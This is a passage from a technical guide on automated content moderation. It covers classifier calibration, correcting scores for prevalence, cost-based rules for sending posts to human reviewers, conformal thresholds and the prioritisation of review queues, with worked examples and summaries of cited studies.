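The same cut-off can give very different results. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Both models read instructions in ordinary language but return only choices and probabilities. The table shows the results, in percentages, of automating decisions with confidence of at least 0.8.

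| Task | Model | Accuracy, all items | Coverage | Accuracy, automated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Bluesky posts | Jev | 86.7 | 71.9 | 94.3 |
| Offensive tweets | Jev | 73.5 | 54.6 | 85.5 |
| Which Reddit rule a comment breaks, if any | Jev | 65.1 | 45.0 | 79.5 |
| Unsafe Bluesky posts | Laya | 66.0 | 19.2 | 63.4 |

Laya was slightly less accurate on the Bluesky posts where it was most confident than on the full set, so sending its least confident decisions to reviewers would be no better than sending random ones. Before choosing a confidence cut-off, an operator needs to measure coverage (the share of posts the model decides without review) and selective risk (its error rate on those posts) on its own traffic.

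### Confident mistakes on severe items

Like accuracy, ECE doesn't measure severity. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 10,000 decisions with 99% confidence, 100 of them are wrong, and those errors could involve insults or death threats. Severe posts are also too rare to affect an average much. Suppose a model judges 100,000 posts and confidently passes all 20 of the level 4 threats among them. Those 20 misses can raise ECE by at most 0.02 percentage points. If the platform reviews only low-confidence decisions, no reviewer will see those threats. Operators also can't assume that severe posts get higher scores, because Yin and colleagues found that a guard's probability of "unsafe" doesn't reliably rise with severity.

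Log loss is more sensitive to confident mistakes. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.6 adds 0.5 to the total, while giving it 0.001 adds 6.9. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had half the ECE of a small Granite Guardian model (12.7% against 25.8%) but 2.7 times its log loss. They also report an *overconfident error rate*, the share of all items that a model gets wrong with over 90% confidence. Neither measure accounts for severity, so an auditor still has to break the results down by severity.

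Calibration can differ by class. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, while OLMo's was 31% on harmful items and 6% on benign ones. A single temperature can't correct a bias towards one decision, because it pulls the probabilities of both "flag" and "don't flag" decisions towards 0.5. On real traffic, it is more useful to group posts by the model's decision than by their true label, and to check how many of the posts it confidently passed were violations. If a model scores several categories separately, each score needs its own check. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes this *classwise* calibration from calibration of the top answer alone.

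**By severity level.** A reliability diagram for level 4 posts would be misleading because all of them violate the policy. The auditor can instead count the level 4 posts that the model passed so confidently that the platform would not send them to review. If 299 level 4 posts include no such misses, the calculation in the previous section puts the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recent open-weight models on matching items in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. A confidence cut-off that made automated decisions 95% accurate in English made them 90.0% accurate in Tamil, doubling the error rate. The largest gap was on safety tasks in Swahili, where accuracy fell 11.6 points more than confidence did.

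With 500 labelled items per language, using a separate temperature for each language reduced average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Using the English temperature for every language made the models underconfident instead. A separate cut-off for each language restored about 95% accuracy, but coverage fell to 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English, so reviewers would have to handle far more Tamil posts. Du and colleagues also warn against testing on machine-translated text. In all 23 comparisons, models scored higher on items that a language model had translated than on the same items translated by people.

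### Correcting for prevalence

A model calibrated on balanced data will greatly overestimate the probability of a violation on a platform where violations are rare. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a test set that is half violations, so nine violating posts get this score for every acceptable one. If 90 of every 1,000 violating posts score 0.9, then 10 of every 1,000 acceptable posts do too. At the same rates, 100,000 posts from a platform where 1% violate the policy would include 90 violating posts and 990 acceptable ones with that score, so only about 8% of the posts scoring 0.9 would be violations.

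Of 100,000 posts on the platform, 1,000 violate the policy and 99,000 are acceptable. About 90 of the violations and 990 of the acceptable posts will score 0.9. The true probability that a post scoring 0.9 violates the policy is 90 / (90 + 990), or about 0.083.

The general formula multiplies the odds from the score by the change in the odds of a violation:

new odds = [score / (1 − score)] × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

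π_old is the prevalence in the calibration data and π_new is the prevalence on the platform. In the example, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/99) / 1 = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12. The correction adds the same constant to every post's log-odds, so the order of the posts doesn't change.

| Score on balanced data | At 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.025% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0003 |
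| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.20 |

Skipping this step can lead to serious mistakes. Suppose a model gives a post a score of 0.9 for being a level 4 threat, and the post is harmless if it isn't one. Under the earlier cost matrix, a platform that treats the score as a probability would expect a cost of 10 for banning the user and alerting the police, and 36 for only removing the post, so it would alert the police. If the true probability is 0.083, the expected costs are about 92 for alerting the police and 5 for removing the post. Eleven out of twelve such police reports would be about innocent people.

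The correction assumes *label shift*, meaning that the proportion of violations changes, but violations and acceptable posts each look the same as before. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the formula from this assumption. The assumption often fails for safety benchmarks, which may contain unusually tricky harmless prompts or violations that researchers wrote themselves. In that case, the nine-to-one ratio in the test set won't hold on the platform.

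An operator also has to know both the old and the new prevalence. The old one is not always obvious, because developers often add extra examples of a rare class to the training data, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes. The new one can come from a random audit sample. Another method estimates it from unlabelled posts by repeatedly correcting the scores for the current guess and averaging them to get the next guess. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) points out that this method assumes calibrated scores, so the scores have to be calibrated first. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the method's estimates became less accurate as calibration worsened, but they were still much closer to the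 truth than with no correction. Correcting for prevalence cannot raise the score of a violation that the model gave a probability of exactly zero.

It is usually best to calibrate on a random sample of the platform's own posts. If the auditor used a stratified sample, the calibration needs the same weights as the error estimate. The resulting scores already reflect the platform's prevalence, so correcting for it again would turn an accurate score of 0.083 into 0.0009.

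## Deciding which items a human should review

A platform should send a post to a reviewer when the review costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. The platform can make this comparison for each post using calibrated probabilities and a cost matrix.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose pₛ is the probability that a post is at severity level s, and C(a, s) is the cost of taking action a on a post at that level. The expected cost of an automatic action is

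cost of action a = Σ pₛ × C(a, s)

A review costs r in reviewer time, plus the harm from any mistakes the reviewer makes. If eₛ is the average cost of reviewers' decisions on posts at level s, then

cost of review = r + Σ pₛ × eₛ

The platform should send the post to review if this is lower than the cost of the best automatic action.

The two posts below are invented. A review costs 2, a wrongful removal costs 20, and reviewers never make mistakes.

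| | Post X | Post Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 2% | 50% |
| Cost of missing it | 500 | 1 |
| Expected cost of leaving the post up | 10 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of removing it | 19.6 | 10 |
| Cost of review | 2 | 2 |
| Cheapest choice | Review | Leave up |

Suppose the model is 98% confident that a post is acceptable, but the remaining 2% is the chance that it is something terrible. That post still needs a review. Another post isn't worth reviewing, even though the model rates it as equally likely to break the policy or comply with it, because a mistake would do little harm. A platform that sends its least certain decisions to reviewers would check the second post and leave the first one up without review.

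Suppose the platform has 1,000 posts like X, 1,000 like Y and time for 1,000 reviews. If it reviews the Y posts, it lets through about 20 severe violations, with a total weighted harm of 12,000. If it reviews the X posts, it lets through about 500 mild violations, with a total weighted harm of 2,500. Reviewing the X posts therefore results in less harm, even though it misses 25 times as many violations. This result depends on the weight given to a severe miss, and X would no longer merit a review if that weight were below 100.

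With a perfect reviewer, the rule gives a range of probabilities for each kind of violation. Leaving a post up costs p × m, where p is the chance of a violation and m is the cost of missing it. Removing it costs (1 − p) × w, where w is the cost of a wrongful removal. Review is the cheapest choice when both exceed r:

r/m < p < 1 − r/w

| Cost of a miss | Review if the chance of a violation is |
|---|---|
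| 1 | Never |
| 5 | 40% to 90% |
| 30 | 7% to 90% |
| 100 | 2% to 90% |
| 500 | 0.4% to 90% |

No single confidence cut-off can reproduce this table. The last row also requires the model to distinguish a 0.2% chance of a severe violation from a 0.8% chance, which is difficult.

A reviewer can be worth using even if they are less accurate than the model. If a reviewer judges posts like X correctly with probability a, whether or not the posts violate the policy, review costs 2 + (1 − a) × 29.6. This is below 10 whenever a is above 73%, even though the model judges 98% of such posts correctly. But a reviewer who is right 75% of the time would remove a quarter of the harmless posts. A platform that finds this unacceptable has probably set the cost of a wrongful removal too low.

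### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule has its roots in Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best way for a pattern-recognition system to decide when not to classify an item. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises Chow's cost-based rule as abstaining when the expected cost of a decision exceeds the cost of rejecting the item. If every error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.1, the system should decide only when it is at least 90% confident.

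Sending the items the model is least confident about to human review is correct when all errors are equally harmful and the model's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule, which applies one confidence threshold to all classes, stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

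Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, regardless of who handles the item next. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) lets that penalty depend on the expert's decision and mentions content moderation as an application. If all errors carry the same penalty and asking the expert adds none, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that item.

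A review is more useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. A reviewer who sees only the words of the parking message has little advantage over the model, but one who can also see earlier messages between the two people might settle the question immediately.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together. They add "defer" as an extra possible answer and count it as correct only on items that the expert judged correctly. Training can then focus on the model's accuracy on items that experts get wrong. The method requires a record of experts' decisions on items whose correct labels are known, which an audit of reviewers could supply.

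These rules treat the burden of a review as fixed, but *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that it changes with the state of the queue when reviewers are scarce.

### Improving the automatic decision first

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested the rule with unequal costs on a problem outside moderation. Their model predicted whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assigned a cost of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the expert is always right, the rule sends a day for review when the chance of error exceeds 1% for a day the model predicts is safe, or 33% for a day it predicts is too warm.

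The researchers estimated the chance of error on 1,208 test days in two ways, using either the model's own confidence or a second model that combined six kinds of signals, including disagreement between models and how unusual the day was. The second model was slightly better at ranking errors above correct decisions, but using it cost 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for confidence alone, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31%. It had only 1,195 training examples from which to learn to estimate risks of around 1% accurately, which is much harder than putting days in roughly the right order.

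Having humans review the days chosen by the second model reduced the daily loss by 78% compared with leaving every decision to the original model. But the original model used a cut-off of 0.5, which makes little sense when a miss counts over 30 times as much as a false alarm. Adjusting the cut-off for this difference, without any human review, reduced the daily loss to 0.596. Compared with that, the review system reduced the loss by only 5%, while routing by plain confidence reduced it by 30%.

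The simulated expert in those comparisons made no mistakes. When Yu and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy to 70%, the review system's cost rose to 1.563 per day, more than twice that of the adjusted automatic system. This happened even though the review rule allowed for the expert's mistakes. The rule compared review only with the model's original decision, not with raising the alarm automatically. An operator should therefore set the best automatic thresholds before working out what human review adds.

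### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Moderation teams increasingly use general language models, whose stated confidence can be unreliable. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model, called a *meta-model*, to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. The language model answers "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The meta-model is a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, and it uses three groups of features:

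- **Token probabilities:** the probability of the most likely answer, its lead over the next one, and how widely the probability is spread over the top five.
- **Stated confidence:** the language model's own rating from 0 to 100, and a band from very low to very high.
- **Reasons for doubt:** whether the language model answered that the evidence or the policy definition was inconclusive.

The researchers also tried asking the language models to reason step by step. They left this out of the reported results because it made the models more confident and harmed their calibration.

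The researchers used 1,680 English texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, counting each pairing of a text and a category as a separate decision, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The videos covered violence and military conflict, drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and children's content. The text test set had about 900 decisions, and the video set about 300. To compare models fairly, the researchers fixed the number of language-model errors at 150 in the text set and 45 in the video set. The test sets therefore don't show how often each model errs in practice, and review would save less for a model that errs less often.

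The table gives the results for text. AUC is the chance that a method gives a random correct decision a higher score than a random error, so 50% is no better than guessing. For single signals, each column shows the best of the three token-probability measures used alone.

| Language model | AUC, best single signal | AUC, meta-model | Reported cost, best single signal | Reported cost, meta-model |
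|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.6% | 93.5% | $132 | $38 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 90.6% | $74 | $51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.1% | 91.7% | $69 | $45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.2% | 87.6% | $122 | $77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 85.7% | 89.8% | $74 | $41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.8% | 86.3% | $97 | $69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 92.1% | $98 | $56 |

The meta-model was better at finding errors for all seven models, though only barely for GPT-4o. On the videos, AUC rose for three of nine models and fell for the other six, mostly by less than a point but by seven points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

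### Recomputing the savings

Never sending anything to review costs $127 in the text test, so the reported costs suggest that the meta-model saves a great deal of money. But the formula behind them counts part of the benefit twice:

reported cost = c_error × missed errors + (c_review − c_error) × caught errors + c_review × unnecessary reviews

The formula adds the cost of errors that reviewers miss and subtracts the cost of errors they catch, so the result is neither a total cost nor a saving. Subtracting the cost of caught errors would make sense if the formula started from the $127, but then missed errors should add nothing, because the $127 already includes them.

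The total that a platform would actually pay is simpler:

total cost = c_error × missed errors + c_review × all reviews

The total cost of missed errors and reviews can be calculated from the published figures. If 150 errors cost $127, each costs about $0.85. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 times that, or about $0.54. For GPT-4o mini, a reported cost of $38 with 148 reviews implies that the meta-model caught about 100 errors and missed 50. The missed errors cost $42 and the reviews $80, for a total of about $123.

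| Language model | Reviews | Errors caught, of 150 | Total cost, meta-model | Total cost, best single signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 148 | 100 | $123 | $219 |
| GPT-4o | 151 | 93 | $130 | $174 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 212 | 116 | $143 | $168 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 227 | 102 | $164 | $210 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 162 | 103 | $128 | $168 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 238 | 110 | $162 | $192 |
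| Qwen3-14B | 205 | 108 | $147 | $135 |

Only GPT-4o mini comes out below $127, the cost of skipping review, and it saves just 3%. The meta-model still beats the single signals for six of the seven models, but at these prices skipping review would usually be cheaper. By the same calculation, reviewing the videos saves no money for any of the nine models.

The problem is the low cost of an error in this study, only about 1.6 times the cost of a review, rather than the meta-model's ability to find errors. If an error cost at least 2.3 times as much as a review, and reviewers corrected every error they saw, a platform would save money with any of the seven meta-models. Missing a credible death threat is far more serious than either ratio implies.

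Bachar and colleagues' sensitivity table can't support their claim that changing the cost ratio doesn't affect their rankings. For GPT-4o mini, the table gives relative costs of 78, 38 and 178 when a review costs 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9 times as much as an error. Under their formula, the relative cost can only rise as reviews get more expensive, so it can't fall from 78 to 38.

They based the cost of an error on the business lost when customers leave, and gave every error the same cost. They acknowledge that real costs vary with severity, the reviewer's expertise and the platform's tolerance for risk. With a fixed cost, the system can't prioritize a possible mistake about a death threat over a more probable mistake about a beer advert. An operator could combine the meta-model's predicted chance of error with a separate estimate of severity and then apply the expected-cost rule.

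### Missing evidence and unclear policy

A language model can be unsure because it lacks facts or because the policy doesn't settle the case. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases with unclear definitions to improve the guidelines or retrain the model.

The parking message doesn't contain enough evidence to judge it, since its meaning depends on who sent it and what happened before. Sending it to a more senior reviewer won't help unless they also see the earlier messages. A song lyric that describes a murder may instead raise a policy question, if the rules don't say how to treat quoted threats. Sending hundreds of such lyrics to reviewers would waste their time and probably produce inconsistent decisions, while a clearer rule could settle them all.

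These answers made up less than 5% of the data. Removing them as features raised the reported cost most visibly for two of the Gemini models, which suggests the answers help predict errors. The experiments did not test whether the language models' stated reasons for uncertainty were correct, or whether the suggested remedies worked.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The expected-cost rule relies on accurate probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to set a threshold that limits average harm even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. An operator labels a random sample of posts and calculates how much harm each possible threshold would have caused.

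Suppose a platform reviews every post that scores above a threshold and leaves the rest up. The loss for a post is the cost of missing it if it is a violation that nobody reviews, and zero otherwise. The platform chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(total loss in the sample + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of posts in the sample, α is the highest average loss the platform will accept, and B is the largest possible loss on one post. Adding B amounts to assuming that the next post will be the worst possible miss.

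For example, let B be 500 and α be 0.1, with a sample of 9,999 posts. The losses below are invented.

| Review posts scoring above | Share reviewed | Total loss in the sample | (Total loss + 500) / 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2% | 1,400 | 0.190 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 620 | 0.112 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 480 | 0.098 |
| 0.02 | 18% | 150 | 0.065 |

The platform should choose 0.05. Without the added 500, it would have chosen 0.10 and reviewed about half as many posts.

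This method needs a large sample when the severity weight is large. With 4,999 posts, the added 500 would use up the whole allowance, so the platform could accept only a threshold with no misses in the sample. With fewer posts, no threshold would pass and the platform would have to review everything. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would raise the minimum sample to 49,999 posts.

The guarantee also covers only losses that can't increase as the platform reviews more posts, such as misses that nobody reviews. If the loss included the price of reviews or reviewers' wrongful removals, more review could increase it, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the loss can then far exceed the method's limit. The guarantee in this example doesn't cover threats that reviewers see and wrongly clear.

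### What an average guarantee leaves out

An average loss of 0.1 per post allows a total loss of 100,000 over a million posts, which is equal to 200 severe misses with a loss of 500 each. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so the threshold from one particular sample can lead to a higher average loss.

In a medical example, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a threshold to miss at most 10% of the pixels showing polyps in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

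A stronger guarantee limits the chance of drawing a misleading sample, but it can require a much larger sample. To keep the average miss rate on level 4 posts at or below 1%, the conformal rule needs at least 99 such posts with no misses. The earlier audit calculation, which gives 95% confidence, needed 299. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for systems that check a chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it.

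Schirmer and colleagues tested limits on missed detections only for mathematical reasoning. A second model scored each step of the solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Both approaches kept the share of undetected wrong solutions within the chosen limit, but strict limits produced many false alarms, especially for Claude.

The experiments on harmful conversations controlled false alarms instead. A detector trained on similar data caught nearly all harmful answers, while Llama Guard caught less than 80% of harmful conversations in another dataset. The guarantee on false alarms held in both cases, but it couldn't make the weaker detector catch more harmful conversations.

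An average can also hide poor results for particular groups. Rafe and Das (2026), in *CHOIR*, used related methods to predict injury severity in 4.04 million Texas crashes. Each prediction was a range of severity levels meant to include the recorded level 90% of the time. With one threshold for everyone, all seven models met that target overall, but one model's ranges included the recorded level only 37.4% of the time for people not wearing seat belts or other restraints. Setting separate thresholds for four safety groups brought every model to about 90% in every group. However, it made predictions for the high-risk groups much vaguer, spanning 3.6 to 4.6 of the five levels.

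*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to limit the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 1%, rather than over all posts. This suits severe errors better, but it still requires that more review never increase the loss and that future posts resemble the sample.

That last condition often fails in moderation. Suppose one post in 10,000 is a severe threat that goes unreviewed, adding 0.05 to the average loss. If people start using a code word that the model doesn't recognise, and the rate rises to five in 10,000, these misses alone add 0.25, well over the limit of 0.1. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a change when the operator knows how much more common each kind of post has become, but a platform is unlikely to know that about a code word it hasn't noticed.

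### Categories that always go to a person

A platform can also require human review for certain decisions, whatever the model's score. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the final decision on account-ban appeals and legally required police reports. The EU similarly bans platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

Such a rule works well for rare, drastic actions. If a mistaken police report costs 100 and a review costs 2, checking every report is worthwhile when more than 2% of them are wrong, assuming that reviewers catch the mistakes. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, a mistaken report would have to cost more than 2,000 to justify checking them all. Even when the calculation doesn't justify review, a platform might require it because it believes people have a right not to face a police investigation based solely on an automated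 decision.

Fixed rules are also useful when the model's probabilities are unreliable. When Yu and colleagues applied their model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, so the system sent everything to review. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, and routing by the model's confidence had the lowest cost at none. The comparison assumed that experts made no mistakes and had unlimited time. A platform entering a new language could similarly review every removal until it has enough labels in that language to set a threshold.

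Platforms should base mandatory review on facts they know for certain, such as the action they are about to take, the language of the post or whether someone has appealed. If the model decides which posts are level 4 threats, a rule to review all of them will miss the parking message when the model rates it 0. A rule to review every post containing "kill" would fill the queue with harmless posts, such as complaints about commuting.

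An auditor also needs to check that the reviews happen. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta laid off thousands of staff, including people who handled account bans and appeals, months after announcing a larger role for AI in that work. Users complained that no person answered their appeals. This doesn't prove that Meta broke its own rule, since AI could handle the early stages and a person the final one. An auditor could settle the question with case records that show who made each final decision and what they saw before making it.

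## Ordering the review queue when reviewers are scarce

The expected-cost rule determines whether each post is worth reviewing separately, assuming a fixed cost per review. Suppose it selects 1,200 posts an hour on a platform whose reviewers can handle 1,000. The backlog grows by 200 posts an hour and reaches 4,800 after a day. If reviewers take the oldest post first, a new post will then wait almost five hours, whether it is an insult or a death threat.

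Order matters less where people can clear the whole queue. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of volunteer Reddit moderators, a little over half of those who used the review queue worked through it in sequence at least part of the time. Many of them cared most about dealing with every item. Large platforms have too many posts for people to review them all. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

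Waits can grow sharply even before the workload exceeds capacity. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its review system. In one example, a team had 1,660 hours of reviewer time. When its workload rose about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, the average time from a post's arrival in the queue to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The wait grew so much because posts arrive in bursts and a team with almost no slack takes a long time to catch up.

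When reviewers are scarce, a platform can rank posts by severity and have reviewers always take the post at the top, so the cut-off depends on how many posts they have time to review. Raising the threshold for review would also shorten the queue, but a fixed threshold that suits an average hour lets the queue overflow in a surge. On a quiet night, it leaves reviewers idle while posts just below it go unchecked.

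### A priority index

A simple ranking estimates how much harm each minute of review would prevent:

priority = chance of violation × severity × expected further views / review minutes

Severity here means harm per view. Expected further views are the views the post will get if nobody reviews it. Past views don't count, because a review can't undo them. The three items below are invented, and each stays up until someone reviews it.

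| Item | Chance of violation | Severity | Further views | Review minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 90 |
| B | 0.1 | 50 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,500 |
| C | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 250 |

The order is B, C, A, although B is probably harmless and A almost certainly breaks the policy. A reviewer with two minutes can prevent an expected 5,000 units of harm by checking B, or 340 by checking both C and A. The order doesn't depend on B's exact severity weight, since B stays ahead of C as long as that weight is above 5.

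Makhijani and colleagues describe a similar measure, "review value", which can combine predicted views, severity and review time. They update the view forecast at the time of review because a post can gain or lose popularity while it waits.

Queueing theory has an older relative of this index, the *c-mu rule*. Suppose posts i and j cause harm at rates cᵢ and cⱼ per minute of waiting and take tᵢ and tⱼ minutes to review. Reviewing i first makes j wait tᵢ minutes, which costs cⱼtᵢ. Reviewing j first costs cᵢtⱼ. Post i should therefore go first if

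cᵢ / tᵢ > cⱼ / tⱼ

The c-mu rule uses harm per minute of waiting, while the priority index uses all the harm still to come. The index suits an overloaded queue, where a post that is passed over may never be reviewed. If reviewers will reach everything by tonight, harm per minute matters more, and a post that will gain 1,000 views over a month can wait behind one that will gain 200 in the next hour.

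Makhijani and colleagues explain why the c-mu rule's guarantees don't apply to moderation. The theory assumes steady arrivals, enough staff, and waiting costs known when a job arrives. On Facebook, arrivals fluctuate, views come in irregular bursts, and nobody knows how severe a post is until someone reviews it. The company therefore uses simulation to predict how a change would work.

The index can also go badly wrong for harms that need only one reader. Suppose the parking message has a 40% chance of being a real threat, and an operator copies its severity of 100 from the earlier cost matrix. With one expected view and one minute of review, it scores 40 and goes last. The mistake is in the units, because the matrix gives the harm of a whole miss, not the harm per view. If the mild miss that sets the matrix's scale is a post like A, with 100 views to come, then missing the threat costs as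 much as 100 such posts, or 10,000 units. The message then scores 4,000 and goes first. An operator can avoid the problem by replacing severity × further views with

harm to the target + harm per view × further views

The parking message also has a time limit. It mentions tonight, so a review tomorrow may be worth nothing.

### Ranking by uncertainty

An early attempt to measure moderation with limited reviewers came from Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They assumed that people can review a fixed share of comments, α, and that the model's decision stands for the rest. *Review efficiency* is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. If reviewers never make mistakes,

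combined accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency

For example, if a model is 92% accurate, people review 10% of comments, and the model is wrong about 40% of those, the combined accuracy of the model and reviewers is 96%. Because toxic comments are rare, the researchers preferred a version of this measure based on AUC.

Researchers compared choosing comments for review by highest toxicity score, p, with choosing them by highest uncertainty, p × (1 − p), which peaks when p is 0.5. They trained versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, on Wikipedia discussions, then tested them on more Wikipedia comments and a million comments from news sites. In these tests, reviewers could check between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

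Ranking by uncertainty gave better overall results across models and review capacities. It raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, although the combined system's AUC rose by only about 0.01. On the Wikipedia comments, switching to uncertainty helped more than any change to the model. A comment that scores 0.99 is almost certainly toxic, and the model will remove it whether or not a reviewer confirms the decision.

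When people could review a large share of comments, ranking them by predicted toxicity found errors more efficiently than ranking them by uncertainty. This began at a smaller share on the news comments, where toxicity was rarer. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that the models produced more false alarms than misses, so reviewers who worked far enough down the list of toxic predictions caught many of the false alarms. The combined system's AUC was still lower than with uncertainty ranking.

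The advantage of reviewing the most uncertain comments first depends on letting the model act without human approval. If a person must approve every removal, comments with a toxicity score of 0.99 stay up until a reviewer reaches them. For platforms that work this way, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest sending reviewers a mix of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments.

Their measures also give every error the same weight. In the example above, C would be reviewed first, with an uncertainty of 0.25. A and B would tie at 0.09 because 0.9 and 0.1 are equally far from 0.5, even though one is a mild insult and the other is 50 times as severe and has ten times the audience.

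### Letting the queue decide what joins it

Lykouris and Weng account for the harm caused by delays in review. In their model, the platform automatically keeps or removes each new post, decides whether to add it to the review queue, and chooses which waiting post people should review next. A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, and a wrongly removed post provides no benefit while it is down.

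The algorithm compares the expected loss a review could prevent with the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Suppose that one in ten posts of some type does 20 units of harm an hour, and the other nine each do 1 unit of good. Keeping a post of this type does an average of 2 units of harm an hour, while removing it loses an average of 0.9 units of good, so the best automatic decision is removal. If people view such posts for 50 hours, removing one without a review has an expected loss of 45 units. The algorithm multiplies this loss by a tuning weight and admits the post to the queue only if the result exceeds the number of posts of that type already waiting. With a weight of 1, it stops admitting them when 45 are waiting and starts again when that number falls.

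The comparison uses the whole range of harm within a type, not just the average, so a small chance of severe harm can justify a review, as it did for post X in the previous section. Reviewers then work on the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly they can review it. High-stakes types can build up longer queues and so tend to get more reviews, but a post's severity doesn't move it forward. An operator who wants reviewers to see the worst threat first would still need something like the priority index.

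The algorithm also has to learn how harmful each type of post is, but it gets labels only for posts that people review. A common solution is to assume that a review is as valuable as the data plausibly allow, so that people check unfamiliar types. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail because the assumed value includes the benefit of reviewing the post itself but not the benefit of using its label to classify later posts. They therefore reserve one priority place in the review queue for a post whose type the model might be classifying wrongly.

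The main results are mathematical bounds on average loss beyond that of an idealised system with the same limited reviewers. If the platform relies only on AI or only on people, this excess can grow at least in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. When the algorithm has information on how harm varies within each type of post, the excess grows no faster than the square root of that time. If posts circulate 100 times as long, this limit rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold. No deterministic policy can improve on square-root growth in general. When the algorithm must learn the harms as it goes, the extra loss from learning shrinks over time.

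These limits describe how losses grow, so an operator can't use them to estimate how much harm the algorithm would prevent on a real platform. In simulations, the algorithm also did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion. The model assumes that reviewers always find the truth and that each post's harm per hour stays constant. The second assumption is a poor fit for posts that go viral.

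In one example, posts arrive early, but reviewers become available only after people have stopped viewing the posts. Total reviewer time looks sufficient, yet no ordering of the queue can prevent any harm. A platform should therefore compare reviewer capacity with arrivals hour by hour.

### Ofcom's code

The UK regulator, Ofcom, recommends how platforms should set priorities in its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). Services that follow the Codes count as complying with the corresponding duties in the Online Safety Act. They can use other methods if they record how these meet the duties. The measures on targets and priorities date from December 2024. Ofcom published the consolidated draft cited here on 25 June 2026 and marked it as not in force. According to Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents*, a later version applied from 30 September to 2 November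 2026 and has also been superseded, so providers should check the current wording.

Measure C5 asks large services, and those at risk of several kinds of illegal harm, to write and apply a policy for prioritising reviews. The policy should take account of three things:

- how many UK users might encounter the item
- how severe the harm could be, including harm to children
- how likely the item is to be illegal, including whether a *trusted flagger*, an organisation with a record of accurate reports, has reported it

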